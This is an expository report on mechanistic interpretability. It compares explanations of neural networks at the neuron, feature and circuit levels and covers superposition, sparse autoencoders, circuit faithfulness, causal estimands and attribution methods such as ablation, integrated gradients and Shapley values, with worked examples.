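# Checking and reconciling explanations of a neural network at the neuron, feature and circuit levels

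## Neurons, features and circuits as units of explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by examining its internal activations and weights as well as its behaviour. An explanation in this field names some parts of the network and describes what each one does. Some researchers use single neurons as the parts. Others train a second network to find "features", which are directions in the first network's activations that tend to have a recognisable meaning. Others describe circuits, which are small groups of connected parts that together produce one behaviour. Three teams could explain the same behaviour of the same model in these three ways, and their explanations might not be compatible. Whether they have to be compatible depends on how neurons, features and circuits relate to one another, which is complicated.

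### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for every token position and updates layer by layer. Two kinds of machinery do the updating. Attention heads move information between positions, so that a head at the end of a sentence can fetch something from the subject near its beginning. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately. Both read the stream and add their output back into it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

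$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its MLP block. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Since every part adds to the same stream, a part in layer 2 can affect a part in layer 20 directly. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared communication channel for this reason.

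An MLP block expands its input into a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to it, and then uses a matrix called the down-projection to shrink the result back to the width of the residual stream. In this report, a neuron is one coordinate of that hidden vector, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for any coordinate axis of the model's internal vectors, including the axes of an MLP block's output. The difference matters because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which makes meaningful quantities more likely to line up with the hidden axes than with the output axes.

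A model has far more neurons than components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). Pythia-1b has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and one MLP block of 8,192 neurons, so it has 144 components and 131,072 neurons. The models that Li and Subramani compared have between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

### Why one neuron may respond to several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, so a list of neurons explains a network less well than it would if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that fires strongly for at least two distinct concepts, where changing its activation affects behaviour connected with both. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that attention heads have the same problem and concludes that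 networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural parts.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer of dimension $n$ linearly representing many more than $n$ features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours stored in two neurons. Red is the activation $(1, 0)$, green is $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue is $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$, so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. Both neurons respond to more than one colour, but a later layer can still read each colour by taking the dot product of the activation with that colour's direction. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, and a threshold at zero removes the false readings. When red and green are both present, each gives a reading of only 1/2, and when all three colours are present,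 their activations cancel to zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed superposition in small trained networks. Barez and colleagues still treat it as a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they may seem, because a rotation alone can produce them, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. For example, if a layer stores two features in two neurons, one along $(1, 1)$ and the other along $(1, -1)$, both neurons respond to both features even though there are as many neurons as features. A neuron that fires for both a river bank and a financial bank may also just be detecting the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most of the neurons shared between two senses of a word were of this kind.

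### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and rewrites it as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

The vectors $v_i$ are the feature directions, which are the same for every input. The numbers $f_i(x)$ are the feature activations, which measure how much of each direction the input contains. The constant $b$ is a bias, and the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is what the features leave unreconstructed. Training penalises the size of the error and also the total size of the $f_i$, the second penalty being there so that only a few features are active on any one input. There are many more features than coordinates, 64 times as many in the case of Marks and colleagues.

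The equation always holds only because the error term includes whatever the features miss. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, the error accounted for only 1–15% of the variance, but deleting the error terms in the residual stream severely impaired the model on their task, so an explanation that mentions only the features can leave out something the model's performance depends on.

A transcoder is trained to approximate a whole MLP block, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a single activation vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) proposed transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because sparse autoencoder features make it hard to trace computation through an MLP block. Each of those features is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder takes the block's input, computes a large set of mostly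 inactive features, and uses them to predict the block's output. During training, the language model stays frozen while the transcoder learns to reduce both its prediction error and the size of its feature activations (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). The transcoder may reach a similar output by a different route, so a finding about its features holds for the original block only as far as the two computations match.

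Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any geometric structure in the activations that predicts and causally affects a concept. In this report, "feature" always means something that an auxiliary network such as these has learned.

### Circuits and how researchers test them

Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph $C = (V, E)$ of the model's computation on some task, where the nodes $V$ are units and the edges $E$ are causal influences between them. The same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes. The definition doesn't specify the type of unit, so the nodes can be components, neurons or features.

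Two interventions do most of the testing. Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a fixed reference value, usually zero or the unit's average over a dataset, to see how far the behaviour suffers. Patching uses a pair of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The experimenter runs the model on the first, overwrites one unit with the value it took on the second, and lets the rest of the computation continue. Marks and colleagues write the resulting change in a measured quantity $m$ as

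$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". Ablation shows whether the unit is necessary, while patching shows whether it carries the difference between these two inputs. Both require a separate run of the model for every unit, so researchers usually choose which units to test using gradient-based scores, which take less compute.

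For a whole circuit, the standard measures are faithfulness and completeness. Write $m(M)$ for the score of the full model, $m(C)$ for the score when everything outside the circuit is at its average value, $m(\overline{C})$ for the score when the circuit itself is at its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the score when every node is. Arora and colleagues measure $m$ as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, average it over a dataset, and define

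$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, a little confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model gives the right verb a logit 4 higher than the wrong verb, and the fully ablated model gives both the same logit. If the difference is 3 for the circuit alone and 1 for the model without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75 and completeness is 0.25. A circuit can score well on faithfulness and badly on completeness if the model has two redundant routes to the answer. A circuit that contains only one route can then score 1 on both measures, because the other route still produces the answer when the first is removed.

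Both formulas also depend on which nodes the researcher includes in the graph. If the graph contains only MLP neurons, the attention heads keep running even when the circuit is empty, so $m(\varnothing)$ is the score of a model with working attention. A faithfulness of 0.9 over neurons is therefore a fraction of a different total than a faithfulness of 0.9 over components.

### Nesting and re-description

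It would be convenient if the levels formed a hierarchy like towns, counties and countries, with every small unit inside exactly one larger unit. For neurons and MLP blocks that is the case. If $h_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $w_k$ its column in the down-projection matrix, the block writes

$$m = \sum_k h_k w_k$$

to the stream, plus a constant if the block has a bias. Each neuron belongs to one block, and nothing is left over. The sum is exact for the vector that the block writes. The effect of that vector on the final prediction passes through later nonlinear layers, and it need not divide up so neatly. Attention heads contain no neurons in this sense, so an explanation over neurons alone omits them altogether.

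Features describe the same activations as neurons, but in a larger set of coordinates, and neither kind of unit nests inside the other. In the three-colour example, setting the first neuron to zero removes all of the reading for red and a quarter of the readings for green and blue. Setting the second to zero leaves red unchanged and removes three quarters of the readings for green and blue. No assignment of neurons to colours fits these results. The description in terms of features is also not unique. The activation $(1, 0)$ equals one unit of red, but it also equals two units of red plus one each of green and blue. The first description is chosen only because it has fewer active features.

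Real dictionaries show the same many-to-many relation. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the features of 13 openly released transcoders with the neurons of the blocks they imitate. Some features were near copies of one neuron, with closely aligned input and output directions. These copies were usually a small part of the dictionary but made up roughly half or more of all feature activity in late layers. But in a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, a matched neuron typically had two such features, and a feature fired about a third as often as its neuron. Other features recombined neurons. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons fired, while the transcoder had features specific to red that each mixed two to four neurons. Many of the remaining features varied from one training run to the next, so a disagreement between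 a neuron explanation and one based on such features might reflect the dictionary more than the model.

Features of the residual stream fit even less well into any hierarchy. The stream at a given layer is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so a feature found there may have no single component as its source. A circuit is a selection of units, and the connections between them, from whichever level the researcher started with, so it is not really a level above neurons and features.

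### Two claims about subject-verb agreement

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so "The key to the cabinet" continues with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) make claims at two levels about how pythia-1b does this. At the component level, attention head 7 in layer 13 carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. At the neuron level, ten neurons at the subject amplify the number signal before the head reads it, and eight neurons at the prediction position turn the head's output into a verb preference. Some of these eight make the correct form less likely.

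They score such claims by necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they set the units to their average values. (If the fully ablated model has no preference, this is one minus completeness.) To measure sufficiency, they patch only these units with their values from the sentence with the other subject, then divide the resulting change in verb preference by the change from swapping the whole sentence.

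| Units in pythia-1b | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The head alone | 67% | 68% |
| The head and the 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| The head and all MLP blocks considered | 83% | 88% |

The gap between the first two rows, 11 and 15 points, does not measure the neurons' contribution, because the neurons sit before and after the head on the same path. Much of their effect passes through the head, so ablating the head already removes it. The effects of components along a path do not add up to the effect of the whole path, so a sum is the wrong test here.

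Adding scores does make sense within the head. Yao and colleagues split its 256-dimensional value output into a single direction, trained to capture the number signal, and the remaining 255 dimensions. The direction has a necessity of 70.9% and the remainder −4.5%, which sum to 66.4%, against 67% for the whole head. Their sufficiency scores, 71.5% and −3.3%, sum to 68.2%, against 68% for the whole head.

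Agreement between the claims about the head and the neurons has to be defined by the effects of interventions. If the ten early neurons work through the head, changing them should change the verb preference, and that change should vanish when the experimenter holds fixed what the head reads from the subject position. Yao and colleagues ran this kind of test on individual neurons and found that, by the end of training, most of the relevant ones acted mainly through this head. A stricter test would change all ten neurons at once, record the resulting value along the single direction inside the head, and then set that direction to the recorded value in an otherwise untouched run. If the two claims agree, the verb preference should move by about the same amount both times.

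Both claims would be incomplete even if they passed, because a second head, in layer 15, and some neurons at the preposition also carry the number signal.

Agreement also has a feature-level account. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found features that detect the subject's number, features that detect the start of a phrase modifying the subject, and features that promote particular verb forms. This account is similar in outline to that of the head in pythia-1b, but no intervention can link the two because they describe different models. To test them against each other, researchers would need a sparse autoencoder or transcoder trained on pythia-1b, and would have to decide which of its features correspond to the signal in the head.

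## Deciding which claims have to agree

The claims about the head and the 18 neurons in pythia-1b are fairly easy to compare, because one team made both using the same sentences and measures. Claims from different teams are rarely this easy to compare. One team might set neurons to zero and report a drop in accuracy, while another patches attention heads and reports a change in logits. It helps to write out each claim in full before asking whether they agree, because doing so resolves some apparent conflicts.

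### Six things to specify

Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention with a formula that covers most of what a claim needs to specify. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on a prompt $x$, let $M$ be a number computed from that output, and let $S$ be the units under study. The experimenter replaces the activations of $S$ with reference activations $\tilde{h}_S$ and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The effect on one prompt is

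$$s(S, x) = M(f(x)) - M\left(f\left(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}\right)\right)$$

and the effect on a behaviour is the average of $s(S, x)$ over a set of prompts that stands for the behaviour. It is safer to specify the behaviour and the prompts separately. Two teams can both study subject-verb agreement, one with short sentences and the other with sentences that put a plural noun between a singular subject and its verb, and get different averages. The formula also leaves open some details of the intervention, such as whether it applies at every token or only at the last one.

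The six things to specify are the unit, the behaviour, the input distribution, the intervention, the reference value and the output measure. An experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much can depend on one of them.

| Item | Yavuz's experiment |
| --- | --- |
| Unit | 12 MLP neurons from layers 14 and 21 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model |
| Behaviour | Picking the right capital city from two options |
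| Input distribution | Ten questions, each preceded by three worked examples |
| Intervention | Overwriting all 12 activations at the last token of the prompt |
| Reference value | Either zero, or the same neurons' values on a different capital question |
| Output measure | The right letter's logit minus the wrong letter's, as a share of its original value |

Setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the output measure by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from another question about capitals changed the measure by 1% at most. So two researchers could both run their experiments correctly and still report opposite conclusions about whether these neurons matter for questions about capitals.

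Each neuron had almost the same activation on every question. The median activation magnitude was 2.53, and a neuron's value on one question typically differed from its average on the others by 0.12. Setting a neuron to zero is therefore a change about 20 times larger than swapping in its value from another question. If effects grow in proportion to the change, the swap should move the output measure by only about 1%, which is close to the observed change. The model's output depends on these neurons being active, but there is no evidence that they carry anything specific to Paris or Stockholm.

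The reference value doesn't always matter this much. Yavuz also used questions that take two steps, such as going from The Lion King to Simba to Scar. In Qwen3-1.7B, setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the gap between the right answer and the intermediate one by 1.31 times its original size, and replacing their values with those from another question lowered it by 1.37 times. It's hard to know in advance whether the reference value will matter for a given set of neurons, so a claim about ablation should always include it.

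### Claims that answer different questions

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this problem using the statistical term "estimand", which means the quantity that would answer the question of interest if computed exactly. The two results about capitals have different estimands, so more data would not make the two numbers agree. Setting neurons to zero measures how much the answer depends on the neurons being active at all, while swapping their values measures how much it depends on how their activity differs between questions.

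A bigger difference is between predicting an output and changing it. Suppose one team trains a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) and finds that the activations $h$ at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a harmful request. A second team overwrites those activations, and the refusal rate stays the same. The first team estimates $p(y \mid h)$, the probability of refusal given the observed activations. The second estimates $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde{h}))$, the probability of refusal when it sets the activations to $\tilde{h}$. Both findings can be right, because an earlier layer might produce both the pattern at $h$ and the refusal, without the pattern causing the refusal.

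Joshi and colleagues cite work on BERT, an older language model, in which a probe identified parts of speech with over 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT's ability to predict words hardly changed. These results don't show a conflict between levels of explanation, because a probe can find parts of speech in BERT even if the model barely uses them to predict words.

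Joshi and colleagues distinguish a third kind of question, about what would have happened in a particular case. For example, if a model answered a harmful prompt, one could ask which change to its activations would have made it refuse that prompt. They argue that patching alone can't settle such questions, because one also has to say what stays fixed. This seems less of an obstacle for neural networks than for people or economies, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything upstream identical. But a rerun can't show that no other unit could have made the same difference.

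The wording of a published claim is a poor guide to what the study measured. Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 compare 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. The wording of about half allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. That share is uncertain, since seven language models agreed only moderately when they rated the strength of the wording. The paper is also inconsistent about the word "encodes". Its instructions for rating claims treat it as one of the strongest causal words, while its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a mere association. So if one paper reports that a neuron encodes number and another reports that a feature does, the shared verb doesn't show that they measured the same thing.

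Two analyses can also disagree when they use the same kind of unit and ask roughly the same question. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on a standard task, where the model should continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale ran the search with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to reduce each circuit to a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

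Two randomly chosen runs led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit in early layers (41% of runs), and the next most common described a small circuit in late layers (28%). Using the same output measure throughout reduced disagreement to 59%. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, it was 27%. These figures come from one model and one task, and a quality threshold removed far more circuits under some output measures than under others. Still, they suggest measuring how often two circuits over components disagree with each other, as a baseline, before interpreting a disagreement between a circuit over neurons and a circuit over components.

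### Three relations between claims

Once two claims concern the same behaviour, inputs and output measure, there are three ways in which they might be related.

Additive agreement means that the scores of the parts sum to the score of the whole. We can reasonably expect this only if the parts make up the whole without overlap or remainder and their effects don't depend on one another. In pythia-1b, the number direction and the other 255 dimensions of the head meet these conditions well enough, but the head and the neurons before and after it do not.

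Causal consistency means that an intervention on the small units has the same result as the corresponding intervention on the large unit. This requires a rule for translating one into the other. In pythia-1b, the rule could turn the activations of the ten early neurons into a value for the number signal inside the head. Causal consistency doesn't require any scores to add up. Suppose two neurons each take the value 0 or 1, and the model's output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

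$$y = \min(1, h_1 + h_2)$$

Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least one of two binary neurons is active, and 0 otherwise. When both neurons are 1, setting either one to zero doesn't change the output, so each has a score of 0. Setting both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the pair has a score of 1. Additive agreement fails because the pair's score is not the sum of the two neurons' scores. But a single variable $Z$, which is 1 when at least one neuron is active, can describe the pair. Any change to the neurons has the same effect on the output as the matching change to $Z$, so the two descriptions are causally consistent.

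Scores can also agree on average when the analyses behind them contradict each other on every sentence. Suppose ablating a whole unit lowers the output by 1 on one sentence and by 0 on another, while a separate analysis of its parts gives totals of 0 and 1 for the same sentences. Both averages are 0.5, so the parts add up to the whole on average.

Mere compatibility means only that both claims could be true of the same model. The two results about capitals are compatible in this way, as are the results about parts of speech in BERT. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that no level of description gives the one "true" decomposition of a network. They compare interpretability with the life sciences, where people study ecosystems, organs and cells without arguing over which is the real level, and choose a level based on what they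 want to predict or control. Similarly, an explanation over components could be best for one purpose and an explanation over features for another. But their argument doesn't mean that claims at different levels are always merely compatible. One of their examples is a neuron in the brain, whose firing biologists can explain by the opening and closing of ion channels. If that explanation predicted no firing when the neuron fired, it would be wrong, however useful it was for other purposes.

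### Marr's levels and mutual constraints

Researchers disagree about how often they should expect more than compatibility between explanations. One influential view comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal digits and carry to the next column, or work in binary. At the implementation level, it could be made of gears or silicon.

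In another example, He and colleagues apply the levels to grammar in language models. A computational claim is that the model completes sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim is that it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then picks a matching verb. An implementation claim is that a certain set of neurons carries the subject's number. They hold that the levels should be consistent, and that an inconsistency calls for further investigation. The best argument for this is that all three claims describe the same network with fixed weights. If the algorithmic claim is right, some part of the network has to carry the subject's number, and changing that part should change the verb.

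Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, describe these constraints as working in both directions. A proposed algorithm gives researchers quantities to look for inside a model, while the architecture limits which algorithms are possible. If someone claims that a transformer computes something no transformer can, the claim fails at the implementation level, without any experiment. They also discuss research that located factual knowledge in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, and later work showing that editing those layers didn't reliably change the facts as expected. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the original researchers may have misdescribed what the layers do because they hadn't first worked out the steps by which the model recalls a fact.

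Marr's framework gives limited direct guidance on neurons, features and circuits. Vilas and colleagues point out that neurons, circuits and modules all describe the implementation, at different degrees of detail. A neuron explanation and a circuit explanation therefore don't sit at two of Marr's levels. Both have to fit the same algorithm, but many different sets of parts could carry it out. On this view, their scores can have different totals, but it would be a failure if one explanation implied that the model computes the subject's number before choosing the verb and the other implied that it never computes the number.

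### The unit as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers often start with neurons or features because they have a method for studying them, and then assume that the behaviour is organised at that level. Hu and colleagues recommend treating this assumption as a hypothesis and testing it against the neighbouring levels. If a single neuron seems to carry some information, researchers should check whether the rest of the population can still do the computation without it. They should also check whether a few neurons are enough when a pattern across many seems to matter.

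Evidence from brains and artificial networks supports this caution. Researchers could still tell from activity in the prefrontal cortex which task an animal was doing after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to it. In artificial networks, how selectively a unit responds is sometimes a poor guide to how much it matters for the task. But other researchers have changed a model's behaviour by manipulating single units with a clear meaning. Neither neurons nor larger groups are always the right unit, so one has to test them case by case.

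The figures for pythia-1b allow a rough test of this kind. Using all the MLP blocks considered, instead of the 18 neurons, raised necessity and sufficiency by only five points each. A small set of neurons therefore seems a reasonable unit for this behaviour in this model, although it does not capture everything.

The choice of unit is one of five principles that Hu and colleagues propose, and the other four help with interpreting a mismatch. Three of these are to distinguish information that is merely present from information the model uses, showing that a part matters from explaining what it does, and explaining the separate parts from explaining how they depend on one another. The fifth is to look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes, and then to reconsider the unit. Hu and colleagues also warn that results depend on how one measures them.

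An ablation alone may not reveal what a part does. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The brief silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so it exaggerates how much the song depends on the region. In language models, removing an attention head can instead understate its importance, because later components partly compensate for the loss.

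Hu and colleagues treat a mismatch between levels as evidence first against the choice of unit. They cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different features, but the subspaces those features occupied were reproducible. In such a case, a claim about the subspace would pass the test even though a claim about one feature would fail. This approach is sensible, but a researcher who can always change the unit after a failed test can protect almost any explanation. It therefore seems important to decide beforehand which results would count against the unit and which against the explanation.

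### Circuits that use different features

Some researchers argue that a layer has no single correct set of features. In their view, different circuits can read the same layer's activations in different ways, and explanations of those circuits don't need to share any units.

Imagine a model that has a direction for each of 1,000 animals, all within a 50-dimensional subspace. The same subspace has 50 directions for attributes such as size and furriness. Every animal direction is a combination of attributes, so one can write this part of the activation in two ways:

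$$a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i(x)\, f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j(x)\, f'_j$$

Here the $f_i$ are animals and the $f'_j$ are attributes. One circuit retrieves facts about elephants and reads the elephant direction. Another determines whether someone with an allergy should worry and reads the furriness direction. If a researcher describes the layer in terms of animals, the elephant circuit has one input, but the allergy circuit has up to 1,000 small ones. If the researcher uses attributes instead, the allergy circuit has one input and the elephant circuit has up to 50.

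Using both lists at once fails because each already sums to the whole activation, so together they give $2a(x)$. Halving all the coefficients would correct the total, but the elephant circuit would then seem to get half its input from the elephant feature and half from the attributes, and the description of the allergy circuit would be equally muddled. No single list describes both circuits as simply as each can be described with its own list.

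The activations for the animals are built out of attributes, so one could call the attributes the real features here. But that description omits the model's circuit for one particular combination of attributes. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes the related point that methods that decompose activations in isolation are likely to find structure that helps describe the activations but might not be the structure the model's computations use.

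A model may also encode knowledge without having a feature for it. For example, a network could make only legal knight moves in chess because many small circuits together rule out the illegal ones, even though no direction represents the rule. The circuit explanation would then have no matching feature explanation, and the missing feature would not be evidence against the circuits.

These arguments are persuasive against requiring features from different explanations to match one to one, but much weaker against requiring causal consistency. In the animal example, if the elephant direction contains 0.2 units of size, adding one unit of elephant also adds 0.2 units of size, and every circuit that reads size receives that change. An explanation in terms of animals and one in terms of attributes therefore make predictions about the same interventions, and if those predictions differ, at least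 one of them is wrong. Translating from attributes to animals is harder than from animals to attributes, because many combinations of animals have the same attributes.

Researchers who doubt that a layer has a single correct set of features have also required the parts of an explanation to add up, but to the weights instead of the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's parameters into components that must sum to the original parameters. Each component should be simple, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a later version of the method to language models. It keeps the sum requirement and adds an adversarial test of whether the components reproduce the model's behaviour. Under this approach, two explanations can use different features as long as each one's components sum to the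 weights and reproduce the model's behaviour.

The three views would lead to different reactions if, for example, someone trained a transcoder on pythia-1b and found no feature for the subject's number. He and colleagues would see an inconsistency to investigate, perhaps by checking whether the transcoder's error term carries the signal. Hu and colleagues would ask whether transcoder features are the wrong unit for this behaviour. Someone who expects circuits to use different features might not be surprised. But if the transcoder explanation predicted that a certain change to the activations would leave the verb as "is", and the model switched to "are", the explanation would have failed on all three views, because the model gives only one output for a given prompt and intervention.

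## Checking whether importance scores add up

Whether the scores of several neurons sum to the score of the group depends on the scoring method as well as on the network. Some methods guarantee the sum, so finding that it holds reveals nothing about the network. With others, the sum holds only if each neuron's effect is independent of the rest. A network with three neurons is enough to show the difference:

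$$y = n_1 n_2 n_3$$

All three neurons have the value 1 on the input of interest, so $y = 1$. The reference value of each is 0. Suppose one researcher explains the output using the three neurons, while another treats $n_1$ and $n_2$ as a single unit, $\{n_1, n_2\}$, next to $n_3$. Four methods give these scores:

| Method | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Sum for $n_1$ and $n_2$ | $\{n_1, n_2\}$ as one unit |
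| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Owen value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### Ablation

When a network's output is the product of three neurons and equals 1, setting any one neuron to 0 lowers the output to 0. Each neuron therefore scores 1, and the scores sum to 3. Setting all three to 0 also lowers the output by only 1, so the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, is 1 − 3 = −2. Ablation scores add up correctly for every group of neurons only if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per neuron, at least over the values tested. A product doesn't meet this condition because the whole output depends on every neuron.

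Sivill and Flach (2023) use this idea in *Shapley Sets* to test for interactions. Let $v(S)$ be the change in output when the units in $S$ move from their reference values to their actual values and all other units stay at their reference values. Two sets of units $A$ and $B$ interact if $v(A \cup B)$ differs from $v(A) + v(B)$. For $n_1$ and the pair $\{n_2, n_3\}$, the joint value is 1 and the separate values are both 0, so they interact. For $n_1$ and $n_2$, the joint and separate values are all 0, because $n_3$ stays at 0 and keeps the output at 0. A researcher who tested only pairs of single units from a reference of zero would wrongly conclude that nothing in this network interacts.

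Sivill and Flach give one joint score to units that interact. In this network, all three neurons would share a score of 1, which is accurate but doesn't distinguish them.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients are a way of dividing the change in output among the units while all of them move together from their reference values to their actual values. If $x'_i$ is the reference value of unit $i$ and $x_i$ its actual value, its score is

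$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

In the example, all three neurons have the value $t$ at step $t$. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $n_1$ is $n_2 n_3 = t^2$, and the integral of $t^2$ from 0 to 1 is 1/3. The three scores of 1/3 sum to 1, the total change in output. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. At every step, the change in the output is the sum of the changes due to each neuron, so the totals over all steps also agree.

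The group's score is the integral of $2t^2$, or 2/3, which is the sum of its members' scores. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) proves that a group's score also stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates within the group. For example, if $n_1$ and $n_2$ are replaced with their sum $s$ and their difference $d$, the output is $(s^2 - d^2)\,n_3/4$, with $s = 2$ and $d = 0$. The score of $s$ is 2/3 and that of $d$ is 0, so the group still gets 2/3. This is useful for comparing neurons with other directions in the same space.

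The group's score does depend on the path, however. Suppose a later unit in the network computes $g = n_1 n_2$, so that $y = g n_3$, and a researcher wants to score $g$. Arora and colleagues describe three ways of applying integrated gradients to internal units like this one:

- Conductance follows $g$ as the neurons move. Since $g = t^2$, it changes at a rate of $2t$, and the derivative of $y$ with respect to $g$ is $t$. The score is the integral of $2t^2$, which is 2/3.
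- IG-inputs averages the derivative along the same path and then multiplies by the total change in $g$. The average of $t$ is 1/2, so the score is 1/2. With 1/3 for $n_3$, the total is only 5/6.
- IG-activations moves $g$ itself and leaves $n_3$ at 1. The derivative is always 1, so the score is 1.

Applying IG-activations to each neuron separately gives every neuron a score of 1, as ablation does. So two researchers who both report integrated gradients could get different totals because one used a version without completeness. Arora and colleagues consider conductance the most principled version, but recent benchmarks don't use it.

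### Shapley and Owen values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are neurons, which switch on one at a time from 0 to 1. A neuron's score is the increase in output when it switches on, averaged over all possible orders. In the example, the output rises only when the last neuron switches on. Each neuron is last in two of the six orders, so each scores 1/3. The scores always sum to the total change in output, because the increases within each order sum to that total.

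If $n_1$ and $n_2$ count as one player, there are only two players and two possible orders. The pair comes last in one of those orders, so it scores 1/2 instead of 2/3. Both calculations are correct, but in the second, $n_1$ and $n_2$ always switch on together.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that a group's value equals the sum of its members' values if the model is a sum of functions that each use only one group and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because they replace missing inputs with the values expected given the inputs present, so one group's inputs can change the values filled in for another. If absent units take a fixed reference value, as in ablation, the first condition is enough.

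Even the first condition is stricter than necessary when the reference value is fixed. Shapley values divide an interaction between two units equally, so a group gets all of it if it contains both units and half if it contains one, whether the players are units or groups. The two calculations can differ only when an interaction involves at least three units. In the example, two of the three neurons are in one group, which gets 2/3 when the neurons are players and 1/2 when the groups are.

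Shapley values also depend on the coordinates. If $s$ and $d$ replace $n_1$ and $n_2$, $d$ is already at its reference value and contributes nothing, so $s$ and $n_3$ each get 1/2. The same two-dimensional part of the network therefore gets a total of 2/3 when described by $n_1$ and $n_2$, but 1/2 when described by $s$ and $d$. Such a disagreement between neurons and rotated directions would not be evidence against either explanation.

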